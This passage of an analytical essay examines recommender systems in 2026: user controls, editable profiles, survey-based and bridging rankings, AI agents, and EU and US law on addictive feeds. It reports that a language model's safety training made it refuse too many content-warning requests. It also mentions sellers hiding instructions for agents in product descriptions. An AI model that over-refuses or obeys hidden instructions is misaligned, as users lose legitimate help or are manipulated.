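In 2026 several platforms began letting people describe what they want in their own words. Yildirim (2026) reports in *YouTube Will Now Let You Customize Your Algorithm Using AI* that YouTube announced custom feeds in September, with "evening wind down with long documentaries" as one example request. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that Facebook added a chatbot prompt in October for adding or removing interests.

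These controls make it easier for users to say what they want, but they don't settle which the system should follow when a user's request conflicts with their behaviour. Trattner notes that Facebook combines the written instructions with its existing signals. Threads, another Meta app, has a similar feature called Dear Algo. Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* quotes an explanation that engaging with a lot of the requested content should also lead the main algorithm to keep showing it. The algorithm could therefore infer a lasting preference from a temporary request.

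The company also decides which requests its control will accept. Instagram extended its topic control to the main feed in June 2026, but users couldn't ask it for more posts from the accounts they follow (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, full headline).

People also find it hard to describe a good feed from scratch. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, the interview that produced the most popular feeds helped people notice gaps and awkward cases in their own descriptions. In *PILOT* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025), ten people compared three sets of controls for building feeds on Bluesky, a social network. They used broad controls to set a direction, reactions to single posts to refine it, and filters to remove things. More controls didn't necessarily feel like more work. Being able to check the result of a change and repair it mattered more than the number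 of controls. The sample is very small, but the finding fits the complaint of Mozilla's volunteers, many of whom worked by trial and error.

### A profile the user can edit

A collaborative filtering system typically represents a person as a list of numbers that she can't interpret or correct. In a newer design, a language model reads her history and writes a description, such as "enjoys slow detective stories and nature documentaries". She can edit this text, and the system uses the edited version to rank items.

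There are two common ways to rank the films. A language model can predict a rating from the profile and a film's description. Or a faster model can turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the system ranks films by how close their embeddings are to the profile's.

In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on past MovieLens ratings. They edited each profile by adding a one-sentence request for more or less of one topic. The 94 topics were 19 genres and 75 content warnings, such as "the dog dies". For each request, the system ranked 100 films, 50 of which matched the topic, before and after the edit.

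The researchers measured the change with a statistic called AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen matching film ranks above a randomly chosen film that doesn't match. With 50 films of each kind, a change of 0.02 moves the matching films by one place on average, which gives the last column here:

| Request | Ranking method | Change in AUC | Average movement of matching films |
|---|---|---|---|
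| More of a topic | Language model | +0.048 | 2.4 places up |
| Less of a topic | Language model | −0.027 | 1.3 places down |
| More of a topic | Embeddings | +0.064 | 3.2 places up |
| Less of a topic | Embeddings | +0.047 | 2.4 places up |

The result in the last row is the opposite of what the user asked for. Zhou and colleagues suspect that any mention of horror, even "does not want to see horror", brings the profile's embedding closer to horror films.

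The language model did better, but it moved unwanted films down by 1.3 places in a list of 100, which is hardly noticeable. Films in unwanted genres fell by 3.3 places, and those with unwanted content warnings by only 0.8. One reason is that the model often lacked information about which films matched. When the researchers added this information to the film descriptions, films with an unwanted content warning fell by 8.6 places. But a system with such labels could filter the films out, and someone who can't bear to watch a dog die would presumably prefer that.

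Safety training caused another problem. The researchers left out 53 of 128 content warnings because the language model too often refused or misunderstood the request, especially when the model had to ask for more of something disturbing.

In *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*, Öncel, Jeong and colleagues (2026) connect a written profile to an ordinary collaborative filtering model. One set of models describes clothes from photographs, films from trailers and songs from recordings, without being given any titles. Another model combines the descriptions of a user's items into a profile. The system then learns to turn this text into numbers that the collaborative filtering model can use.

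The readable profile made the recommendations less accurate. A standard measure of how near the top a system ranks the items people chose fell by 3 to 6 per cent for films, 3 to 18 per cent for clothes and 9 to 32 per cent for music, depending on the underlying model. Öncel and colleagues' claim that performance doesn't deteriorate significantly is fair for films but not for music.

Editing the profile usually had the intended effect. Removing a genre made it rarer among the top 20 films, and adding one made it more common, although the effect was much weaker for some genres than for others. Changing "enjoys horror" to "dislikes horror" worked consistently only after the researchers trained the system on profiles that included dislikes. A company that offers editable profiles would therefore need to test negative requests separately.

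Neither study involved live users. The edits came from templates and language models, whereas real people may write vaguer requests or contradict them the next evening. Zhou and colleagues give the example "do not encourage me to watch more than two movies per week", which their test doesn't cover. A request like this expresses a second-order desire very clearly, but reordering a list of films can't satisfy it because it is about when to stop watching.

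### Predicting survey answers

A platform can also change the value model for everybody, so that users don't have to manage anything. One way is to rank posts by what users say about them in surveys. Few people answer surveys and nobody could rate every post, so platforms use the answers they get to train a model that predicts the missing ones.

Suppose a platform asks "Is this post worth your time?" after a tiny share of views and collects 200,000 answers. It trains a model to predict the answers from what it knows about each person and post. The model can estimate the chance of a "yes" for any user and any post. Suppose a woman has never answered a survey, but people with similar histories usually say no to posts about celebrity quarrels. Those posts will get a low estimate for her even if she tends to click on them. The platform adds the estimate to its value model as another weighted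 term.

The correlation of about 0.2 that one platform reported between its predictions and people's answers is weak but still useful, because a feed picks a few posts from many. If opinions of posts follow a bell curve and the system picks the 10 posts with the highest predictions out of 500, their real ratings will average about half a standard deviation above the mean. With perfect predictions, they would average 2.4 standard deviations above it.

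Using predicted answers is better than nothing, but it mostly gives users what similar people said they wanted. A user with unusual wishes who never answers will get predictions based on people unlike her. The evidence on how this works with real users comes mostly from companies' own tests, because the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues used people's actual answers, not predictions.

### Bridging and third-party rankers

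Bridging-based ranking promotes posts that people on both sides of a divide value. An invented example shows how this differs from ranking by overall approval:

| | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 70% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Post B | 35% | 30% | 32.5% | 30% |

Ranking by the average puts A first, and ranking by the lower figure, a simple form of bridging, puts B first. Under bridging, a writer can't make up for strong disapproval from the other side with strong approval from her own.

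Three of the five rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge used a form of bridging. One replaced political posts with posts that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable. Another scored posts only on their text, and promoted those that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The third did the same but also demoted posts that contained insults or moral outrage.

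The third ranking reduced hostility without detectably worsening people's experience. The estimates for the other two were in the same direction but not statistically significant, and with about 1,300 to 1,400 people in each group, the differences could be due to chance. So Stray and colleagues provide only weak evidence that bridging by itself reduces hostility. Across all five rankings, general trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence.

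Bridging doesn't leave preferences in the user's hands. The participants became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own, and the researchers, not the participants, had chosen this direction. Stray and colleagues say their goal is constructive conflict, not agreement. Many people would share that goal, but a platform that adopted bridging would still decide which attitudes its feed should encourage.

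The experiment also showed that outsiders can rank a platform's feed. The browser extension took the first 30 to 50 items from Facebook, X or Reddit and sent them to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the user saw them. The same technique could let people choose a ranker made by a newspaper, a university or a group of parents. Users could then choose an objective for their feed without having to design one.

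Nobody knows yet how people would choose among rankers. Stray and colleagues assigned the rankings at random and didn't tell participants which one they had. Someone who enjoys political fights could pick a ranker that finds more of them. The study's extension also didn't work on phones, where most social media use happens. Only 55 per cent of the 17,095 people who installed it kept it for at least a week and completed a survey.

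### Agents that filter for a person

An AI agent could receive recommendations in the user's place. Such an agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that can compare options and act on them, for example by booking a flight. In the position paper *Who Are We Recommending To? Recommender Systems in the Agentic Web*, Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues at Spotify (2026) name three conditions for safely delegating a choice: the person can state her preferences in advance, the agent can check the outcome, and a mistake would do little harm.

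Reordering the usual printer paper meets all three conditions. Choosing a dress for a friend's wedding fails the first two, because the person works out what she wants partly by looking at dresses, and no agent can check whether one feels right. For such choices, Abdollahpouri and colleagues would let the agent prepare a shortlist at most.

An agent could fix some of the problems with hotel lists. It could read all 400 listings, so a hotel in 400th place would no longer be almost invisible. It could also apply ten requirements at once and remember them next time. Autoplay and cliffhangers wouldn't keep it watching. A designer could also judge the recommendations by whether they met the person's requirements rather than by how long they held her attention.

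But agents are least suited to the choices that feeds mostly involve. Abdollahpouri and colleagues put "What should I watch tonight?" near the human end of their scale. An agent could still remove the dieting videos from Dana's feed if she asked it to, but it couldn't discover a taste for jazz on her behalf.

Agents also create new opportunities for influence. Sellers might exaggerate in their products' machine-readable descriptions or hide instructions there that a language model may follow. A platform could let payments affect the quality scores it supplies to agents, and the user might never see a list with sponsored items labeled. The agent's maker may also have something to sell, so the user would depend on one more recommender, and the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues found that chatbots can be persuasive sellers. Abdollahpouri and colleagues suggest auditable records of the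 agent's decisions, but their paper contains no experiment on any of this.

### The burden of control

In their 2020 review, Milano and colleagues argue that solutions that rely on users, such as an adjustable "ethical filter" and settings for opting out of experiments, shift responsibility for protecting people's rights and interests from the company to the users. A company could then blame users who dislike their feeds for not changing the settings, even if they had no realistic chance of managing them all.

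They add that people who understand the technology will be better protected than people who don't. The evidence on YouTube supports this, since nearly half of survey respondents didn't know about the button that worked best in the simulations. Better design can narrow the gap. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* reports that people gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos when they had Mozilla's one-click button, and 37 when they had only YouTube's own controls. A few very active people made this comparison unreliable, but after Mozilla excluded them the ratio was about the same and statistically significant.

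Their third point is that settings reveal sensitive information. If a user excludes a subject, the company can infer that she may find it distressing. Requests in plain language reveal more. The content warnings in the SteerEval test include miscarriage and eating disorders, and someone who asks to avoid these may be disclosing part of her medical history. Dear Algo requests are public posts, so other users can read them too. A third-party ranker needs access to much of what a person sees. Stray and colleagues collected 196 million items from the feeds of consenting participants and 84 million records of their reactions. Running the ranker on the user's own device would avoid sending most of this data to anyone new.

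The objection is strongest against controls that people have to find, understand and keep adjusting. It applies less to survey-based or bridging-based ranking, which protect people who never open the settings. Their weakness is that the company decides what is good for everyone. A sensible design would combine a decent default with a few controls that reliably work as described. Trattner similarly holds that better controls can't replace safe defaults.

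### When the feed has shaped the answer

Every remedy that relies on people saying what they want assumes that the recommender hasn't already shaped their answer. If Dana had an editable profile after six months of dieting videos, it might read "interested in discipline, fasting and low-calorie food", and she would probably approve it. In a survey, she would say the videos were worth her time, and an agent following her instructions would fetch more.

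The way a system asks users what they want can influence their answers. YouTube's custom feeds suggest requests, and Yildirim's suggestions included "cozy pop girl feed". If such suggestions are based on past viewing, a user who accepts one is confirming the system's guess. If a language model drafts a profile from her history, the draft could pull her stated preferences towards it, as displayed ratings pulled people's own ratings towards them.

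A platform could reduce this risk by asking new users what they want before it shows them a feed, and by showing them their old answers later. Dana might be startled to read that she joined to learn to make bread. But the platform shouldn't hold her to her first answer forever, since people also change for good reasons. Unlike clicks alone, editable profiles at least make the change visible.

### What a better ranking costs the platform

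A company may also lose money by ranking content the way its users would prefer. Most of the rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge appeared to reduce the time people spent on Facebook, so a company that chose rankings by time spent would have rejected them. Stray and colleagues conclude that economic trade-offs don't rule out healthier algorithms. That is a reasonable reading for X, where use rose, but on Facebook someone would have to accept a small loss unless users came back more often over the years.

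Third-party rankers and agents can work without persuading the company to change its objective, but they threaten its income more directly. Abdollahpouri and colleagues point out that sponsored placements lose their effect when no human sees the list. A platform that depends on advertising therefore has a reason to block outside rankers and agents from its feed or charge them for access.

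## What does the law now require?

A company that gives up profitable viewing time may lose ground to its rivals unless a law binds them all. As of early December 2026, European law required platforms to disclose their main ranking criteria. The largest platforms also had to offer a feed without profiling and reduce the risks created by their recommender systems. No European law in force banned ranking by engagement, but the European Commission, which enforces the rules against the largest platforms, was pressing TikTok to stop relying on viewing time. In the United States, California and New York had passed laws restricting children's feeds. Google, Meta and TikTok were challenging California's restrictions as violations of free speech.

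### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. Some of its duties apply to all online platforms except those run by small companies. Others apply only to very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. TikTok, for example, has about 170 million.

| Article | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Online platforms | No interface that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions |
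| 27 | Online platforms with recommenders | A plain statement of the main ranking criteria and why they matter, and easy access to any options for changing them |
| 34 | Very large platforms | A yearly assessment of the systemic risks of the service, including its recommender |
| 35 | Very large platforms | Reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks |
| 38 | Very large platforms | At least one option for each recommender that doesn't use profiling |

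A company can breach Article 25 without hiding anything, so the article is in one way broader than the philosophers' definition of manipulation as covert influence. But it excludes practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers, and it applies only to interfaces. A hard-to-find cancel button is clearly part of an interface, but it is less clear whether the order of posts counts as part of one if none of the buttons around them are misleading.

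Under Article 27, a video app has to explain which criteria matter most, but it doesn't have to publish their numerical weights the way X did in August 2026. A user who reads the terms may learn that viewing time counts, but not that the app has classified her as interested in dieting. The article is more useful against hidden commercial aims, because a booking site would have to list commission if it were among the most important criteria.

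Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as her interests. A feed of the newest posts from accounts she follows would satisfy Article 38, and so would a list of what is popular in her country. But the article doesn't make a feed without profiling the default or specify how long a user's choice must last. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained to a court in Amsterdam that Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the profiled feed after they had chosen the one without profiling. In October 2025 the judge found that this broke the DSA, partly because the design was manipulative, and ordered Meta to make the choice last for Dutch users. Meta said it would appeal.

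According to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026), the risks in Article 34 include effects on fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being, but not changes in what people like. A feed that gives an adult a taste for home renovation therefore breaks no rule, but if a feed leads users towards starvation, the company must assess that risk. Risk assessment suits harms to autonomy that develop over months in some users and never in others. The company assesses itself first. If the Commission then finds that the company has failed in its duties, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

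### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's definition of an AI system mentions recommendations as one kind of output, so it can cover a recommender that learns from data. But the ban applies only if all of these conditions hold:

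- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- Someone therefore takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A traveller who books a slightly less suitable hotel because of a hidden commission suffers far less than significant harm. Dana's dieting is dangerous enough, but a regulator would also have to show that the feed used a purposefully manipulative technique, and the system had only learned which videos she watched late at night. According to the Act's preamble, the regulator would not have to prove that anyone intended the harm, but it would still have to prove that the feed used such a technique.

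If Dana were fourteen, a second ban would fit her case better. It covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, and it doesn't require a manipulative technique. The regulator would still have to prove that the system distorted her behaviour and that significant harm was at least likely.

### The case against TikTok

The Commission began formal proceedings against TikTok under the DSA in 2024. It issued three sets of preliminary findings in 2026, on addictive design in February, on the protection of minors in July, and on the "rabbit hole effect" in November.

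The February findings concern infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and TikTok's highly personalised recommender. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok did not properly assess how these features could harm users and disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. Users can easily dismiss its time-management tools, and parental controls take time and skill to set up. The Commission thought TikTok should disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks and change its recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

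The November findings focus on the recommender itself. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials called them the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major platform's engagement-based recommender. The investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, including "what I eat in a day" videos like the ones in Dana's feed. They were concerned that hundreds of such videos in a row can harm someone even if no single one would.

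TikTok had itself acknowledged in its 2025 risk report that repeated viewing of what it calls "Concentrated Content" may harm well-being (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). Its main safeguard is "dispersion", which means not showing similar videos in a row on themes that could become a problem through repetition. TikTok doesn't specify in the report how much repetition it allows.

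TikTok rated the risk as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. It supported the lower rating by citing removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that break no rules, and as Isola points out, one can't tell from the number of removals whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme.

Martin also describes an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, concerning a 16-year-old American who died by suicide in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. He had been in a control group of about 10 per cent of users, from whom TikTok withheld changes designed to prevent this kind of repetition. We can't conclude that the changes would have saved him, and a company needs a comparison to learn whether a safeguard works. But the case illustrates why Milano and colleagues think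 A/B testing exposes users to risk.

According to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026), the Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit preferences, stop relying on viewing time to recommend videos, and make its controls more accessible. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it already gives users "direct and intuitive control". But the Commission says tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. This fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that recommendations for a rejected topic returned when simulated accounts began watching it again.

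The proposed changes would help some users more than others. Ruth, who hates the dieting videos but keeps watching them, could tell the feed to stop showing them, and her late-night viewing would no longer outweigh that request. Dana would ask for more of them, so to protect her TikTok would have to limit repetition even when a user wants it. That is a reason to make dispersion work too.

It is also unclear what ending reliance on viewing time would mean in practice. A feed ranked by predicted survey answers would aim at explicit preferences, but the predictions could still rely on viewing time. Banning that use too would leave the system with little information about the many people who never answer surveys or tap a button.

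These findings are not a final decision, and TikTok can examine the evidence and respond. On 30 November, the European Commission (2026) still described TikTok as "preliminarily" in breach. Officials told reporters they were looking at other platforms too.

### An off switch for addictive features

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had not taken positions on it by 12 November, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). If they pass the Act, it will apply a year after it enters into force.

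Article 10 would forbid interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to materially distort their economic behaviour in other ways. The wording is close to that of Article 25 of the DSA, but the new rule would cover every company that deals with consumers online, including a streaming service such as Netflix, which doesn't host its users' videos. A blacklist would ban ten practices outright, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision.

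Another clause, which could matter more for feeds, would explicitly count continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision" (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). Someone scrolling through a free feed buys nothing, so a company might argue that it hasn't affected any economic decision she makes. Under the proposal, continuing to scroll for another ten minutes could be a transactional decision.

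The proposal also changes who counts as vulnerable. A person could qualify because of her circumstances, but only if they are serious enough to impair her judgement. Sibony and colleagues welcome the move away from fixed categories such as age and disability. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, is less satisfied, because exhaustion or loneliness can also change how people respond to commercial pressure. An adult who lingers on dieting videos at midnight because she is tired and has just seen her friends at the beach might not meet the test.

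Article 17 covers autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks that reward daily use, and some interactions with AI. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) describes it as largely requiring companies to let users turn these features off. The Commission considered having them off by default for everyone but rejected this, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience.

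Domínguez de Olazábal answers that people can enjoy a service without wanting the company to keep testing ways to hold them there longer than they intended. In the Commission's consultation, 58 per cent of those who supported EU action on addictive design preferred that consumers opt in to these features. This is weak evidence about the public, since it leaves out everyone who opposed action. Domínguez de Olazábal also fears that companies will make the controls so tiresome that people blame the law, as happened with cookie banners.

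The Commission's concern for consumers' experience has some basis, since about half of the people in the Netflix experiment planned to turn autoplay back on. But wrongly leaving autoplay on does more harm than wrongly turning it off, because someone who likes it will notice at once that it is off and can switch it on, while someone who would be happier without it may never think to look for the switch. The worry about business models is harder to accept, at least where the income comes from time that people wish they hadn't spent. The Commission itself estimates that the whole package would prevent €13.7 billion a year in consumer losses, including the value of lost time.

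### The EU KIDS Act

In September 2026, the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would give minors more protection than an off switch. Article 9 would ban social media and video platforms from using designs that are intended or likely to make minors use the platform compulsively or excessively. The designs it names include autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, and notifications that pull minors back (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*). Platforms would have to apply the protections to every user unless an age check had shown that the user was over 18.

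Children under 13 generally couldn't have an account. Those aged 13 and 14 could have only a limited "mini account" that a parent sets up and supervises, and those 15 and older could open their own.

The proposal would also prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children, according to Martin. Officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired this rule. The rule could be weak, because platforms already combine engagement with other signals. If regulators read "solely" literally, a platform could comply with a value model that gives 99 per cent of its weight to clicks and viewing time and 1 per cent to survey answers.

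### Juries and judges in the United States

Congress had not passed a national law on children's feeds by the end of September 2026. *Is the Kids Online Safety Act the ‘Social Reckoning’* (Mackiewicz, 2026) describes two bills under consideration, one of which the House of Representatives had passed. That bill shares its name with the European KIDS Act but is unrelated to it. Much of the pressure on platforms has come from lawsuits instead.

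Section 230, part of a 1996 law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs in these suits tend to attack a platform's design and its statements about safety, not individual posts. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to hear an early appeal by Meta in a group of social media addiction cases. According to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*, the court held that Section 230 can be a defence against liability but doesn't make a company immune from being sued.

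In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing apps that harmed young people and failing to warn them, and awarded one plaintiff $6 million. Both companies said they would appeal. The same month, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer law 75,000 times and imposed a $375 million penalty.

The New Mexico case then went to a judge, Bryan Biedscheid, who ruled on 6 August that Meta had created a public nuisance. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reports his finding that Meta had intentionally used endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and recommendations to keep users, especially teenagers, on its platforms longer. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million, including $420 million for treatment. He also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, about three hours a day, and required warnings on the platforms.

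But Biedscheid did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or the recommender system, although he had blamed them for part of the harm. According to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026), he reasoned that other platforms use the same features, so restricting only Meta's would put it at a disadvantage. This is a fair point about a single lawsuit, and it also supports legislation, which can bind every company at once. An order to change the ranking would probably also have faced challenges under Section 230 and the First Amendment. The safeguards apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline, and Meta said it would appeal.

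On 26 August Meta settled another case, over claims that it had deliberately designed Instagram and Facebook to encourage addictive behaviour in teenagers and had misled the public about safety.

### A mirror of the user's interests

California's SB 976 bars platforms from giving minors "addictive feeds", meaning feeds personalised using their past behaviour, unless a parent consents. It also limits a minor's default feed to an hour a day. Google, Meta and TikTok asked a federal court to block these provisions, arguing that the First Amendment protects the selection of posts as speech.

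On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block California's addictive-feeds law. The companies had relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court treated a platform's moderation choices as protected expression. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, reports that Davila distinguished that case. He reasoned that a platform makes a value judgement when it bans self-harm videos, but that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". On his reasoning, a platform that shows a user cat videos has only predicted that she will watch them, and no one at the company needs to think the videos are good.

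Comparing a feed to a mirror is misleading because a feed shows a guess based on behaviour, not a direct reflection, as the word "perceived" suggests. When a user stops at a video for twelve seconds, the system can't tell fascination from disgust. On X, the values that the algorithm amplified correlated slightly negatively with users' own, so the feed reflected many of them poorly.

A mirror also doesn't change a person's interests, whereas a feed can influence the behaviour it learns from. Switching on X's algorithm changed people's opinions on current events, but the evidence that feeds change lasting tastes is much weaker. In the Chinese experiment with bedtime reminders, the lasting change seems to have been mainly in the information the system had about its users, which is closer to Davila's image.

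But the ruling could be right even if the mirror metaphor is wrong. The First Amendment protects expression, and a feed could change its users without expressing anything, much as a slot machine can. This distinction also makes California's position consistent. According to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026), the state argues that personalised feeds are "habit-forming, addictive, and cause an array of harms to children". That would make little sense if "mirror" meant that feeds have no influence of their own, but it fits if the word means only that the company isn't conveying a message.

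The weights in the value model are a harder problem for the judge's reasoning. A company can predict that a user will comment on a post without expressing an opinion, but somebody decides how much a comment counts. When Facebook changed its weights in 2018 to favour "meaningful social interactions", it acted on a judgement about which uses of its site were better. A company expresses much less when it uses A/B tests to find whatever weights raise retention. Two feeds could therefore use the same formula even though only one reflects a view about what people should see.

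The Supreme Court left this question open in *Moody*. The majority said it was not dealing with feeds that respond solely to users' behaviour and apply no independent content standards. Real feeds rarely fit that description exactly, because they also demote clickbait, repetition or doubtful news.

A platform that claims its feed as its own speech may also find it harder to disclaim responsibility for what the feed recommends. In 2024 another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, considered the case of a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended a "blackout challenge" video to her. The court reasoned that if TikTok's recommendations are its own expression, Section 230 doesn't protect them, because that law covers only what other people post.

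### The appeal and the free-speech objections

Davila again refused to pause the law later in August, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. MediaPost's *Platforms Petition Court To Block Kids Recommendation Restrictions* (2026) reports that Meta warned it would have to "fundamentally transform its services" without quick relief. The companies pressed their case before an appeals court in September, and California filed its defence of the law with the Ninth Circuit on 6 October.

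California went further in September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1709, which bans personalised feeds and autoplay for users under 16. Fines of up to $50,000 per affected minor would begin on 1 January 2027, according to *Meta sues California to block under-16 feed and autoplay ban* (Rijo, 2026). Google, Meta and TikTok sued in November. New York's rules, which restrict personalised feeds for under-18s without parental consent, take effect on 25 January, according to *New York's SAFE for Kids rules will restrict addictive algorithmic feeds* (Kalau, 2026).

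The companies argue that AB 1709 overrides parents' choices as well as the platforms' editorial discretion, according to the Dispute Index's summary, *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026). Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also wants the courts to block the law, which he calls "deeply flawed on many levels" in *Banning Personalized Social Media Content Feeds for Minors Is Unproductive and Misguided* (2026).

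Leaving the choice to parents doesn't remove the constitutional problem either, because children have free-speech rights. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The majority doubted that a state may require parental consent before a child can receive protected speech. SB 976 doesn't ban any videos, and a teenager can still search for one or follow the person who made it, but she can search only for what she knows about. Ellie House began to question her sexuality because of recommendations she hadn't asked for, and a fourteen-year-old in her position might not know what to look for.

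A separate objection to age checks is that a platform may have to check adults too in order to identify children, and some adults will have good reasons to read or post anonymously. Giving everyone a less personalised feed would avoid the need for age checks, but it would also restrict adults, who have a stronger claim than children to choose for themselves.

If the appeals court accepts that these feeds are mere prediction, California may need to show little more than a reasonable purpose. If it treats them as protected speech, the state will have to justify the restriction with evidence. In the video game case, the Court rejected studies that showed only a correlation between violent games and aggression. California would have better evidence, since randomised experiments have shown that feeds and autoplay affect behaviour. But most tested adults, and few measured harm.
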